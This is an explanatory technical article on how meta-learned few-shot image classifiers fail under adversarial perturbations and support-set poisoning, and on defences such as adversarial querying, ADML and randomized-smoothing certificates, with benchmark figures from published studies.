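# Robustness of meta-learned models to adversarial inputs at inference time: stability bounds and the cost in few-shot learning

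## What is a meta-learner, and what does the attacker change?

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, is a branch of machine learning in which a model trains on many small learning problems so that it can learn a new one from a handful of labelled examples. An ordinary neural network needs many labelled examples of the categories it has to recognise, and for some categories nobody has that many. *Meta-Learning with Differentiable Closed-Form Solvers* (Bertinetto, Torr and colleagues, 2018) mentions rare animal species, which are hard to observe, and drug discovery, where budgets limit how much biological data a campaign can collect. Most research on the robustness of meta-learning concerns images.

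An attacker can often make an accurate image-classifying neural network return a wrong label with high confidence by changing a photograph's pixel values by amounts too small to see. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example, and much of what they know about such examples comes from networks with large training sets and a fixed list of classes. A meta-learned model has neither, and it builds its final classifier only when the few examples of a new task arrive. The attacker waits until then. Any resistance that classifier has must come from earlier training on other classes or from the few examples.

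### Tasks and the two loops

A *task* is a small classification problem, such as telling five breeds of dog apart. In the theory, each task is a draw from an unknown *task distribution* $\mu$ and has its own distribution $D$ over labelled inputs $(x, y)$. The learner trains on $m$ tasks, with $n$ labelled examples from each.

In practice, experimenters build the tasks from one large data set. A common choice is miniImageNet, which *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (Snell, Swersky and Zemel, 2017) describes as 100 classes with 600 colour photographs each, all 84 by 84 pixels. Of these classes, 64 are used for training, 16 for validation and 20 for testing. To make a task, the experimenter picks a few classes at random, usually five, and takes some images of each as the *support set* and other images of the same classes as the *query set*. The model adapts on the support set and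 is tested on the query set.

The number of support images per class is the *shot*, so five classes with five shots give $n = 25$ support images. Lee, Maji and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Learning with Differentiable Convex Optimization*, added 30 query images per task during training and 75 during testing. The 64 training classes yield about 7.6 million different sets of five, so training has plenty of distinct tasks, but they all reuse the same 64 classes, none of which appears in testing.

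Training runs in two nested loops. In the *inner loop*, the learner starts from shared parameters $w$ and fits them to one task's support set, which gives task-specific parameters $u$. In the *outer loop*, it measures the loss of $u$ on the query set and updates $w$ so that the next round of fitting will give a better $u$. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) point out in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* that the test error within a task thus serves as training error for the meta-learner. After training, $w$ stays fixed. For a new task, the learner computes $u$ from the labelled support images and uses it to label the query images.

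### How five meta-learners adapt

Meta-learners differ mainly in how they compute $u$ from $w$ and in how much of the network changes in the process. The amount that changes matters under attack because a frozen layer keeps any robustness it gained in training. The five rules below date from 2017 to 2019, and the robustness studies build on them.

Model-agnostic meta-learning, or MAML, is the method of Finn and colleagues. It moves every parameter of the network by one or a few steps of gradient descent on the support loss:

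$$u = w - \eta \nabla L(w, S)$$

Here $L(w, S)$ is the average loss on the support set $S$, and $\eta$ is the step size. The outer loop differentiates through this step, which already contains a gradient, so MAML requires second derivatives. These take a lot of computation for large networks, so first-order variants leave them out.

In a prototypical network, or ProtoNet, no weights change. The network turns each support image into a feature vector, and the average of the vectors in class $k$ becomes that class's prototype $c_k$. A query image gets the label of the nearest prototype. Snell and colleagues show, by expanding the square, that with squared Euclidean distance this is a linear classifier on the features. Class $k$ has the weight vector $2c_k$ and the offset $-c_k \cdot c_k$, and the remaining term is the same for every class, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

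R2-D2, from Bertinetto and colleagues, also keeps the feature extractor fixed during a task, but fits a new last layer on top. It uses ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights and can be solved with one formula, without iteration. The formula normally requires inverting a matrix with as many rows as the feature vector has entries. An algebraic identity replaces this matrix with an $n$-by-$n$ one, 25 by 25 for five classes and five shots, which makes the computation fast enough to repeat for every training task.

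In MetaOptNet, Lee and colleagues kept this division of labour but replaced ridge regression with a linear support vector machine, a classifier that favours boundaries with a wide margin between classes. No single formula gives its solution, but the problem is convex and has one optimum, so the outer loop can compute gradients from the conditions that hold at that optimum, without storing the solver's steps.

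Proximal meta-learning lets every parameter move but ties it to its starting point with a penalty. Wang and Arora (2024), in *On the Stability and Generalization of Meta-Learning*, define the adapted model as

$$u = \arg\min_{u'} \; L(u', S) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|u' - w\|^2$$

A large $\lambda$ keeps $u$ near $w$, and a small one gives the few examples more say. The learner can solve this problem exactly or approach the solution by gradient descent with step size $\eta$. The outer update turns out to be simple. The gradient of the minimised objective with respect to $w$ is $-\lambda(u - w)$, so a step of size $\gamma$ gives

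$$w \leftarrow w + \gamma\lambda \, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} (u_j - w)$$

The shared model moves a fraction $\gamma\lambda$ of the way towards the average of the adapted models, which requires no second derivatives. During training, this scheme uses the same $n$ examples of a task to fit $u$ and to score it, with no separate query set.

### What the attacker may change

An inference-time attack comes after adaptation. By then $u$ no longer changes and the support set has done its work. The attacker picks a query input $x$ and submits a replacement $x'$ for it. Wang and Arora write $B(x)$ for the set of inputs from which the attacker may choose, and they leave it general; it could be a list of prepared transformations of the image. Most experiments use a box around $x$:

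$$B(x) = \{x' : |x'_i - x_i| \le \epsilon \text{ for every coordinate } i\}$$

The number $\epsilon$ is the *perturbation budget*. When pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1, a common budget is 8/255. Digital images often store 256 levels per colour channel, so this budget lets each value move by at most eight levels, about 3% of the range. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used the box as a convenient stand-in for "looks the same to a person" and left fuller notions of visual similarity to later research.

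The *robust loss* is the largest loss that the attacker can cause within the set:

$$\tilde{\ell}(u; x, y) = \max_{x' \in B(x)} \ell(u; x', y)$$

*Clean accuracy* is the share of unaltered query inputs that the model labels correctly, and *robust accuracy* is the share it still labels correctly after the attacker has had a chance to alter each one. The original $x$ belongs to $B(x)$, so the robust loss is never lower than the ordinary loss.

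For a deep network the maximum is hard to compute exactly, so experimenters approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). In *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Learning*, Goldblum, Fowl and Goldstein (2019) used PGD to attack few-shot learners, with a budget of 8/255, a step size of 2/255 and 20 steps.

1. Start from a random change $\delta$ within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at $x + \delta$ with respect to the input, and keep only its signs: plus where a higher pixel value raises the loss, minus where a lower one does.
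3. Add 2/255 times these signs to $\delta$.
4. Wherever a coordinate of $\delta$ now exceeds the budget, cut it back to 8/255 or −8/255.
5. Stop if the model gives a wrong label. Otherwise return to step 2, until the 20 steps run out.

The attack changes only the input, while the parameters stay fixed. Each coordinate of the perturbation can go from −8/255 to 8/255 in eight steps, which leaves the attack room to change direction. The fast gradient sign method, an older and weaker attack from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), takes a single step of size $\epsilon$ from the original image.

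PGD finds a damaging input but does not prove that it is the worst one, so robust accuracy measured with PGD is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. To check how far off this estimate might be, Mądry and colleagues started the attack from 100,000 random points around individual test images. The final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, but acknowledged that isolated, more damaging inputs might exist. PGD also assumes the attacker can compute gradients of $u$, which requires knowing either the adapted model or enough about the shared model and the support set to rebuild it.

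### Why small changes add up

For a linear classifier the worst case has an exact formula, which makes the mechanism easy to see. Let the score be $v \cdot x + b$ and let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$. The classifier is right when the *margin* $y(v \cdot x + b)$ is positive. Now the attacker adds $\delta_i$ to coordinate $i$, with $|\delta_i| \le \epsilon$. This changes the margin by $y v_i \delta_i$, and the lowest value the attacker can reach is $-\epsilon|v_i|$, by setting $\delta_i = -\epsilon \, y \, \mathrm{sign}(v_i)$. The coordinates do not interfere with one another, so the losses add:

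$$\min_{|\delta_i| \le \epsilon} y\big(v \cdot (x + \delta) + b\big) = y(v \cdot x + b) - \epsilon \sum_i |v_i|$$

A miniImageNet photograph has 84 × 84 × 3 = 21,168 coordinates. Suppose that every weight has an absolute value of 0.01 and that the photograph has a margin of 2. Changing one coordinate by 8/255 lowers the margin by only about 0.0003. But changing 6,375 coordinates, or 30% of them, by this amount brings the margin to zero, and changing one more flips the label. An attacker who changes every coordinate by 8/255 lowers the margin by 6.64, to −4.64. Changing every coordinate by 3/255 is enough to flip the label.

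Random noise of the same size has almost no effect here. If a coin flip decides whether each coordinate goes up or down by 8/255, the effects mostly cancel, and the margin typically shifts by about 0.05. The attack works because all its small changes move the margin in the same direction.

The attack also works better with more coordinates, because the budget for each coordinate stays the same while the sum of the absolute weights grows. With the same weights and the same margin of 2, a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels would lose 0.25 at a budget of 8/255 and keep its label. Goodfellow and colleagues based their account of adversarial examples on this growth with dimension. In their test on handwritten digits, the optimal change raised the error of a logistic regression that told 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%. They allowed a quarter of the pixel range, eight times the budget above, though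 people can still read such digits easily.

ProtoNet, R2-D2 and MetaOptNet all end in a linear classifier like the one in the example, but theirs works on features instead of pixels. For two ProtoNet classes with prototypes $c_a$ and $c_b$, the weight vector is $2(c_a - c_b)$. If the attacker can shift each feature by at most $\tau$, the margin can fall by up to $2\tau$ times the sum of the absolute differences between the two prototypes. How large $\tau$ becomes for a pixel change of 8/255 depends on the feature extractor, and ordinary training does nothing to limit it. This is consistent with the 0.00% robust accuracy that Goldblum and colleagues measured for all three methods on miniImageNet after ordinary training. A support vector machine makes the margin wide relative to the features of clean images, but this helps little when a small change in the pixels moves the features far.

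### The risk on a new task

One task reveals little about a meta-learner. Its purpose is to do well on average over tasks it has not met. Write $u(w, S)$ for the model that adaptation produces from $w$ and the support set $S$. The *transfer risk* is then

$$R(w) = \mathbb{E}_{D \sim \mu} \; \mathbb{E}_{S \sim D^n} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D} \big[\, \ell(u(w, S); x, y) \,\big]$$

Read from the left, the formula draws a new task, draws $n$ labelled examples from it, adapts, and records the loss on a fresh input from the same task. The *robust transfer risk* changes only the last part:

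$$R_{\mathrm{rob}}(w) = \mathbb{E}_{D \sim \mu} \; \mathbb{E}_{S \sim D^n} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D} \Big[ \max_{x' \in B(x)} \ell(u(w, S); x', y) \Big]$$

The maximum is inside all three averages, so the attacker sees the task, the adapted model and the input before choosing $x'$, and can choose a different $x'$ for each input. The attacker does not change the support set $S$. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the robust transfer risk equals one minus the expected robust accuracy. Benchmarks estimate this risk from a finite number of held-out tasks, using PGD to approximate the maximum. Stability theory limits how far the risk can exceed the robust loss on the training tasks.

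The formula does not specify the adaptation rule, so a defender may choose to alter the support examples. In Wang and Arora's robust variant, the learner fits $u$ with the robust loss, which amounts to training on attacked copies of the support images. Goldblum and colleagues usually adapt on unaltered support images. In both cases, the attacker changes only the query.

### Poisoned examples and unfavourable tasks

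An attacker can also alter the support set. *Adversarial Attacks are a Surprisingly Strong Baseline for Poisoning Few-Shot Meta-Learners* (2022) distinguishes this attack, called poisoning, from attacks on the query images. The attacker changes some of the labelled examples before adaptation so that the learner arrives at a bad $u$, and leaves the queries unchanged. One successful poisoning can spoil the answers to every query in the task, whereas a query attack has to be repeated for each image.

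Poisoning also requires a different gradient, one that passes through the adaptation step, because the attacker must work out how a changed support image changes $u$. The 2022 paper optimises all the poisoned images jointly in this way and compares them with a simpler method, the swap attack, which puts ordinary adversarial images into the support set. The jointly optimised images did not do significantly better than the swap attack when transferred to other learners. *Towards A Conceptually Simple Defensive Approach for Few-shot classifiers* (2021) describes an attacker who never finds out how the model classifies the queries. That attacker uses an extension of PGD to raise the loss on the support set itself, and hopes that the damage carries over to unseen queries.

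In the remaining case nobody tampers with an input at all, and the tasks themselves are the trouble. A learner that minimises its average loss over training tasks can do very badly on the hard or rare ones, and the mix of tasks may shift between training and use. Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2020), in *Task-Robust Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, give the example of face recognition from a few images across different demographic groups. Their remedy replaces the average with the largest value. If $F_j(w)$ is the query loss after adaptation to training task $j$, MAML and the task-robust version solve, respectively,

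$$\min_w \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} F_j(w) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min_w \max_{j} F_j(w)$$

A weighted average cannot exceed its largest term, so the maximum loss over tasks is also the worst case over all mixtures of the training tasks. This is why the solution of Collins and colleagues remains robust when the task proportions change. It does not protect against altered pixels, because the maximum is over tasks and every $F_j$ still uses clean query images. A model could reach the same low loss on every task and still mislabel every query image once its pixel values change by 8/255.

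## How badly do ordinary meta-learners fail under attack?

Meta-learners trained only on clean images lose all their accuracy under a standard attack. Goldblum and colleagues measured this for ProtoNet, R2-D2 and MetaOptNet on miniImageNet and on CIFAR-FS, a few-shot data set of small colour photographs from CIFAR-100. Each model adapted to five clean support images per class, then classified query images attacked with 20 steps of PGD at a budget of 8/255. The standard error over 150,000 test samples is below 0.13 percentage points.

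| Query images | ProtoNet | R2-D2 | MetaOptNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniImageNet, clean | 70.23% | 73.02% | 78.12% |
| CIFAR-FS, clean | 79.66% | 82.81% | 84.11% |
| Either data set, attacked | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

A rounded score of 0.00% means at most seven correct answers in 150,000, while random guessing among five classes would get about 30,000 right. The attacked models do worse than guessing because PGD uses the true label to push each prediction away from it. The three models also scored 0.00% with one support image per class. MAML, which Goldblum and colleagues tested separately, fell from 60.25% to 0.03% on five-shot miniImageNet.

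### Adapting on attacked images

Meta-training takes a lot of compute, and making it robust takes even more, so it would be convenient to leave it unchanged and make the model robust during adaptation instead. Goldblum and colleagues tried this with MAML, the only one of the four learners that retrains the whole network for each task. They took a MAML model meta-trained on clean images and adapted it with adversarial training, using seven steps of PGD to alter the support images before the model learned from them.

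They ran the same test on Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 greyscale images of each.

| MAML, trained on clean images | Clean accuracy, ordinary adaptation | Clean accuracy, adversarial adaptation | Robust accuracy, ordinary adaptation | Robust accuracy, adversarial adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniImageNet, 5-shot | 60.25% | 32.45% | 0.03% | 1.55% |
| miniImageNet, 1-shot | 45.04% | 33.18% | 0.03% | 0.20% |
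| Omniglot, 5-shot | 97.12% | 97.71% | 82.28% | 87.94% |
| Omniglot, 1-shot | 91.50% | 91.60% | 68.46% | 74.66% |

On five-shot miniImageNet, adversarial fine-tuning lowers MAML's clean accuracy by almost 28 points and raises its robust accuracy by only 1.5 points. Much of this is probably due to how little training is involved. MAML took ten gradient steps on 25 images, whereas standard adversarial training makes many passes through tens of thousands of images.

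The Omniglot result is much better, but Omniglot is an easy case. Its images have 27 times fewer coordinates than a miniImageNet photograph, so the attacker has fewer small changes to combine. They also show dark strokes on a plain background, a contrast that a change of 8/255 barely alters. Xu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Yet Meta Learning Can Adapt Fast, It Can Also Break Easily*, treated changes of up to 0.3 as unnoticeable on Omniglot, nearly ten times as much. If Goldblum and colleagues kept to their general budget of 8/255 on this data set, the 87.94% comes from a mild test. Even so, the attack made more than 9% of the correct answers wrong, and Goldblum and colleagues judged the result too low for a robust classifier.

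### Why a better last layer does not help

For ProtoNet, R2-D2 and MetaOptNet, write $\phi$ for the feature extractor, which stays frozen during a task, and $h$ for whatever classifier sits on top of it. For an image $x$, the attacker can produce any feature vector in the set

$$\phi(B(x)) = \{\phi(x') : x' \in B(x)\}$$

Suppose $x$ is a photograph of a beagle, $z$ is a photograph of a poodle, and the sets $\phi(B(x))$ and $\phi(B(z))$ share a feature vector. The classifier $h$ must give that vector a single label, which will be wrong for at least one of the photographs. No choice of $h$ can therefore protect both, however wide its margin or however carefully it is fitted. Whether the sets overlap depends only on $\phi$ and the attack budget, and training on clean images does nothing to prevent it.

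This argument doesn't prove that the sets overlap for every pair of images in the benchmark. An extractor could have some features that the attacker can barely change, and a classifier that used only those might withstand the attack. But the learner would have to identify those features, and clean support images carry no information about which they are. Attacked support images carry some, but MAML reached only 1.55% even with such images and with every layer free to change.

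### Cleaning the image first

A different repair leaves the whole classifier unchanged and filters its input. Goldblum and colleagues placed two filters in front of an ordinary R2-D2 on five-shot CIFAR-FS. DefenseGAN replaces each test image with the nearest image that a generative network can produce, in the hope that a network trained on natural photographs cannot reproduce the attacker's changes. The superresolution defence removes noise with wavelet filters, then restores fine detail with another network.

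Each filter needs its own trained network, and a few-shot user may not have the data to train one. The experimenters avoided this problem by training both networks on all of CIFAR-100, which includes the classes that CIFAR-FS holds back for testing. They also replaced DefenseGAN's original generator with a stronger one, because the original could not represent these images well enough.

Robust accuracy reached only 28.05% with the DefenseGAN filter and 23.00% with the superresolution filter. Clean accuracy fell from 82.81% to a reported 35.15% with both filters, a figure that calls for caution because the match is an odd coincidence for such different procedures. An R2-D2 model meta-trained with attacked queries did far better, with 44.80% robust accuracy and 69.25% clean accuracy.

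The robust figures may also overstate how well the filters work, because Goldblum and colleagues do not state whether PGD computed its gradients through the filter or only through the classifier behind it. An attacker who knows about a filter will take it into account, and Goldblum and colleagues mention later attacks that badly weakened DefenseGAN.

### How far to trust a measured robust accuracy

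PGD can miss damaging changes, so the robust accuracy measured with it may be too high. This hardly matters for the ordinary meta-learners, whose accuracy under PGD is already near zero. It matters more for figures well above zero, such as the 28.05% for DefenseGAN or the 87.94% for Omniglot.

A weak attack can make a model look more robust than it is. Goldblum and colleagues attacked the ordinary R2-D2 on five-shot miniImageNet with two iterations of DeepFool, an older method that looks for the nearest decision boundary. The model's accuracy was 7.91%, even though DeepFool was not limited to the perturbation budget of 8/255. PGD with 20 random starts reduced accuracy to 0.0%.

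Weak attacks are one source of inflated figures. Another is *gradient masking*, in which a model gives the attacker useless gradients without becoming any more robust. Suppose that a network multiplies all its class scores by 1,000. The largest score stays the largest, so no label changes. For the usual cross-entropy loss, the derivative with respect to the score of class $k$ is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s_k} = p_k - \mathbf{1}[k = y]$$

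where $p_k$ is the probability that the network assigns to class $k$. A gap of 1 between two scores has become a gap of 1,000, so the computer rounds the probability of the top class to exactly 1 and the others to 0. If the top class is the right one, every derivative is zero. PGD takes the sign of zero and stays where it is, and robust accuracy appears to equal clean accuracy.

As a check, Goldblum and colleagues tested R2-D2 on attacks that do not use its own gradients. They created the altered images against a different network, a ResNet-12. The ordinary R2-D2 again got 0.00% right on CIFAR-FS, so an attacker does not need access to the model.

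A more systematic check is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020. It runs four attacks with fixed settings, which *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists:

- Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size, with cross-entropy loss.
- Auto-PGD aimed at particular wrong labels, with a loss that divides one difference between scores by another. Multiplying every score by 1,000 leaves this ratio unchanged, so the trick above fails.
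- FAB, which searches for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary.
- Square Attack, which tries random square-shaped changes, keeps those that raise the loss and needs no gradients.

*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) points out that Square Attack makes useless gradients unlikely to inflate the result. According to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), AutoAttack is still the standard tool of RobustBench, the reference benchmark for adversarial robustness. Ordinary classifiers with plenty of data collapse under attack too, as the meta-learners do. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a broad comparison of image classifiers, reports that AutoAttack brings nearly all models without robustness training below 10% accuracy.

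Goldblum and colleagues tested their defended R2-D2 with more restarts instead of AutoAttack. With 20 random starts, its robust accuracy fell from 31.52% to 30.31% on miniImageNet but rose from 44.80% to 46.57% on CIFAR-FS. Extra restarts cannot raise robust accuracy, so the two CIFAR-FS figures probably come from different test samples or training runs, and a gap of a point or two between methods in this benchmark means little.

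### Few-shot models in 2025 and 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated the benchmark on ordinary ProtoNet, R2-D2 or MAML models in 2025 or 2026. Recent tests mostly take CLIP, OpenAI's network trained to match images with captions, or a similar large model, and adapt it with a few labelled images per class. These models were trained on far more data than a miniImageNet learner, but without a defence their accuracy also collapses under attack. *Few-Shot Adversarial Low-Rank Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025) adapted CLIP with one image per class by training small additions to its weights. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 70.24% to 15.14% under the single-step attack and to 4.73% under PGD. On a data set of food photographs, PGD lowered it from 84.99% to 2.90%. Among the first four data sets, accuracy held up best on Caltech, a set of everyday objects, where it fell from 94.20% to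 26.26%.

Defended few-shot models also remain weak. *Learning What Not to Learn* (2026) reports a score across 11 data sets that corresponds to the harmonic mean of clean and robust accuracy. The best method scored 30.11% with 16 images per class. Robust accuracy is the lower of the two, so it cannot exceed this mean, and the method therefore resisted the attack on fewer than a third of the images on average. *Evolution-based Region Adversarial Prompt Learning for Robustness Enhancement in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that its defence outperformed an earlier one under AutoAttack on 10 of 11 data sets.

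AutoAttack cannot be used on some few-shot systems. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) tests a defended detector of faulty products that has no classification layer to produce the scores AutoAttack needs. The paper instead uses an adaptive attack, designed for this defence, which passes gradients through every part of the system. On the industrial data set MVTec-AD, the detector's score for ranking faulty images above sound ones fell from 97.7 to 76.2 under PGD and to 67.1 under the adaptive attack (chance is 50). On a second data set, the score for locating faults was lower under PGD (72.1) than under the adaptive attack (79.1). Neither attack was stronger in every test, so a careful evaluation runs several and uses the worst result.

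*ANROT-HELANet* (Lee, Dam and colleagues, 2025) claims that its few-shot network withstands perturbations of up to 0.30. This is almost ten times 8/255, the budget at which the defended R2-D2 kept less than a third of its answers correct on miniImageNet. Such a large claim needs support from tests with strong, many-step attacks and at least one gradient-free attack.

### Guarantees from random noise

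A *certificate* is a proof that no change to an image below a certain size can alter its predicted label, so the share of images that are correctly labelled and have a certificate is a lower bound on robust accuracy. In *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning*, Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues (2022) extended randomized smoothing to prototype classifiers, and they describe the result as the first theoretical robustness guarantee for few-shot classification.

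The method replaces the extractor $\phi$, whose feature vectors must have length 1, with its average over noisy copies of the image:

$$g(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)} \big[\phi(x + \xi)\big]$$

This average cannot change quickly, however erratic $\phi$ is. Move $x$ in the direction of a unit vector $v$. The rate at which $g$ changes is $\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\mathbb{E}[\phi(x+\xi)\,(\xi \cdot v)]$. Since $\phi$ has length 1, this vector is no longer than $\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\mathbb{E}|\xi \cdot v|$. The product $\xi \cdot v$ is a single normal variable with standard deviation $\sigma$, and its average absolute value is $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$. So moving the image by a distance $d$ moves its features by at most $Ld$, with

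$$L = \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi\sigma^2}}$$

The number of pixels has dropped out. What remains is the distance from $g(x)$ to the boundary between the nearest prototype $c_1$ and the second nearest $c_2$:

$$\gamma = \frac{\|c_2 - g(x)\|^2 - \|c_1 - g(x)\|^2}{2\|c_2 - c_1\|}, \qquad r = \frac{\gamma}{L}$$

Any change to the image with Euclidean length below $r$ moves the features by less than $\gamma$, so the label stays the same. The paper squares the norm in the denominator of $\gamma$, both in its formula and in its algorithm, but its derivation leads to the unsquared version above. If the experiments also used the square, the certified radii were too large wherever the two prototypes were less than 1 apart.

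For example, if $\sigma = 1$, then $L$ is about 0.80. If the prototypes are 1 apart and their squared distances from $g(x)$ are 0.3 and 0.8, then $\gamma = 0.25$ and $r$ is about 0.31.

This guarantee limits the total length of the change, whereas the benchmark limits the change to each pixel value separately. On an 84 by 84 photograph with values from 0 to 1, an attacker who changes every coordinate by 8/255 makes a change of length 4.56. A radius of 0.31 covers every such attack only if each coordinate changes by at most about half a grey level. A better extractor could not raise the radius to 4.56 at $\sigma = 1$, because $g(x)$ and the midpoint between the prototypes both lie within distance 1 of the origin, so $\gamma$ cannot exceed 2 and $r$ cannot exceed 2.5. More noise would raise this limit, but at $\sigma = 1$ the standard deviation of the noise already equals the whole pixel range.

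Because $g(x)$ can't be computed exactly, Pautov and colleagues estimate it from noisy copies of $x$, adding 1,000 at a time until one prototype is clearly the nearest. If 500,000 copies aren't enough, the classifier abstains. To estimate a squared distance, they multiply results from two independent batches, because squaring a single noisy average would overestimate it on average. With their usual settings and five classes, the probability that an image's certificate is wrong is at most about 0.6%.

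They tested a ProtoNet with four convolutional layers on 500 images from each of three data sets: miniImageNet, CIFAR-FS and a collection of bird photographs. The classifier abstained on 1.2% to 3.8% of the images, depending on the data set, the number of shots and the required confidence. On one graphics card, certifying a bird photograph took an average of 0.044 seconds with batches of 1,000 copies and 4.7 seconds with batches of 100,000. PGD damaged the smoothed models more than a single-step attack did, especially with larger changes, but the models still performed well.

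### When the attacker alters the support set

The certificate assumes the prototypes are fixed, but poisoned support images move them. Xu and colleagues poisoned MAML's support images on five-shot miniImageNet with a perturbation budget of 8/255, counting only tasks on which the clean model scored above 55%. Altering one of the 25 support images lowered accuracy on unaltered queries from 63.3% to 48.2%, and altering ten lowered it to 16.2%, while random noise on ten images lowered it by about one point. *Adversarial Attacks are a Surprisingly Strong Baseline for Poisoning Few-Shot Meta-Learners* reports a similar drop for Simple CNAPs, a prototype learner that also adapts its extractor to the task. With a fifth of the support images altered, its accuracy on ImageNet tasks fell from 52.2% to 14.8% on queries not used to design the attack. The attacker needs to know the model well, though.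 In a CIFAR-100 test with much larger changes to half of the support set, accuracy fell from 54.5% to 3.6% on the model used to compute the changes, but only from 40.1% to 28.9% on the same type of learner with a different extractor. Certificates also exist for poisoning, starting with *FCert* (2024), which its paper describes as the first certified defence against poisoning in few-shot classification.

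## How are meta-learners trained to resist attacks?

Adversarial adaptation and input filters do little to protect a meta-learner trained only on clean images, so the defender has to include attacked images in meta-training. Unlike in ordinary adversarial training, the defender can choose to attack the support images of the inner loop, the query images of the outer loop, or both.

Write $S$ and $Q$ for the clean support and query sets of a training task, and $\tilde S$ and $\tilde Q$ for attacked copies of them. As before, $u(w, S)$ is the model that adaptation produces, and $L$ is the average loss. The methods below differ in the loss that they minimise on each training task:

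| Method | Loss on one training task |
|---|---|
| Ordinary MAML | $L(u(w,S),\, Q)$ |
| ADML | $L(u(w,\tilde S),\, Q)$ and $L(u(w,S),\, \tilde Q)$, in turn |
| Adversarial querying | $L(u(w,S),\, \tilde Q)$ |
| Attacks on both sets | $L(u(w,\tilde S),\, \tilde Q)$ |
| Robustness-regularized MAML | $L(u(w,S),\, Q) + \rho\, L(u(w,S),\, \tilde Q)$ |

### ADML: clean and attacked images in both loops

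ADML, short for adversarial meta-learner, comes from *Adversarial Meta-Learning* (Yin, Tang and colleagues, 2018) and was the first attempt to make a meta-learner robust. It extends MAML as follows:

1. Draw a batch of tasks. For each one, take the clean support images (25 for five classes and five shots) and make an attacked copy of each with the single-step fast gradient sign method.
2. Starting from $w$, adapt to the clean copies, which gives a model $u_c$. Starting from $w$ again, adapt to the attacked copies, which gives a second model $u_a$.
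3. Take 15 clean query images per class and make an attacked copy of each.
4. Update $w$ to lower the loss of $u_a$ on the clean query images.
5. Update $w$ to lower the loss of $u_c$ on the attacked query images.

In steps 4 and 5, the model that adapted to attacked images has to classify clean ones, and the model that adapted to clean images has to classify attacked ones. Yin and colleagues hoped this would move $w$ to a point from which adapting to either kind of image gives a model that can classify both.

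The ADML paper tested whether ADML's crossing matters by comparing it with MAML-AD, a simpler method that runs ordinary MAML on pooled clean and attacked images in each loop. All models adapted to clean support images on five-shot miniImageNet. The single-step attack lowered accuracy from 61.45% to 36.65% for MAML and from 57.13% to 41.65% for MAML-AD, but only from 59.38% to 57.03% for ADML.

There are good reasons to doubt the remarkably small drop of 2.35 points. Yin and colleagues used the same single-step attack for training and testing, with a budget of $\epsilon = 2$ in training and budgets of 2 and 0.2 in testing. They do not state the pixel scale, but if it runs from 0 to 255, the larger budget is a quarter of the usual 8/255. On five-shot CIFAR-100, ADML classified 65.68% of the attacked queries correctly at $\epsilon = 2$ but only 59.15% at $\epsilon = 0.2$. True robust accuracy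 cannot rise with the budget, because an attacker with a larger budget can also make any smaller change. The attack at $\epsilon = 2$ must therefore have missed many damaging changes within its budget.

Another of their results suggests a cause. After adapting to attacked support images from CIFAR-100, MAML-AD classified 58.92% of the attacked queries correctly but only 48.37% of the clean ones, so the attack apparently made the images easier to classify. The attack uses the true label to compute each change, so changes to images of the same class may share a pattern. A model that adapts to labelled examples of this pattern can use it to recognise the class, which raises accuracy without showing that the model resists attacks.

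### Adversarial querying: attacks on the query set only

Goldblum and colleagues keep only the part of ADML in which a model adapts to clean images and then faces attacked ones. Their method, adversarial querying, solves

$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{S,(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{x' \in B(x)} \ell\big(u(w,S);\, x', y\big) \Big]$$

where the average runs over the training tasks. Each round of training has four steps:

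1. Draw a batch of tasks, each with a support set and a query set.
2. Adapt $w$ to the clean support set by the meta-learner's usual rule, which gives $u$.
3. Attack the query images with PGD, using the gradients of $u$.
4. Update $w$ to lower the loss of $u$ on the attacked query images, differentiating through the adaptation in step 2.

The attack in step 3 targets the adapted model, just as it will after deployment. Step 4 then passes what the attack has revealed back to the shared model. For MAML with one inner step, the chain rule gives

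$$\nabla_w L(u, \tilde Q) = \big(I - \eta \nabla^2 L(w, S)\big)\, \nabla_u L(u, \tilde Q)$$

if the attacked images stay fixed during the update. The gradient on the right shows how the adapted model would have to change to resist these images better, and the matrix in front of it converts that into a change of the starting point. This is how $w$ can become more robust even though the inner loop uses only clean images. In ProtoNet, R2-D2 and MetaOptNet, the gradient passes through the prototypes or the last-layer solver instead, so adversarial querying works with these learners too.

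On miniImageNet, under 20-step PGD with a budget of 8/255, the four learners scored as follows after adversarial querying:

| Learner | Clean, 1-shot | Robust, 1-shot | Clean, 5-shot | Robust, 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 21.42% | 17.90% | 33.45% | 23.07% |
| ProtoNet | 33.31% | 17.69% | 52.04% | 27.99% |
| R2-D2 | 37.91% | 20.59% | 57.87% | 31.52% |
| MetaOptNet | 43.74% | 18.37% | 60.71% | 28.08% |

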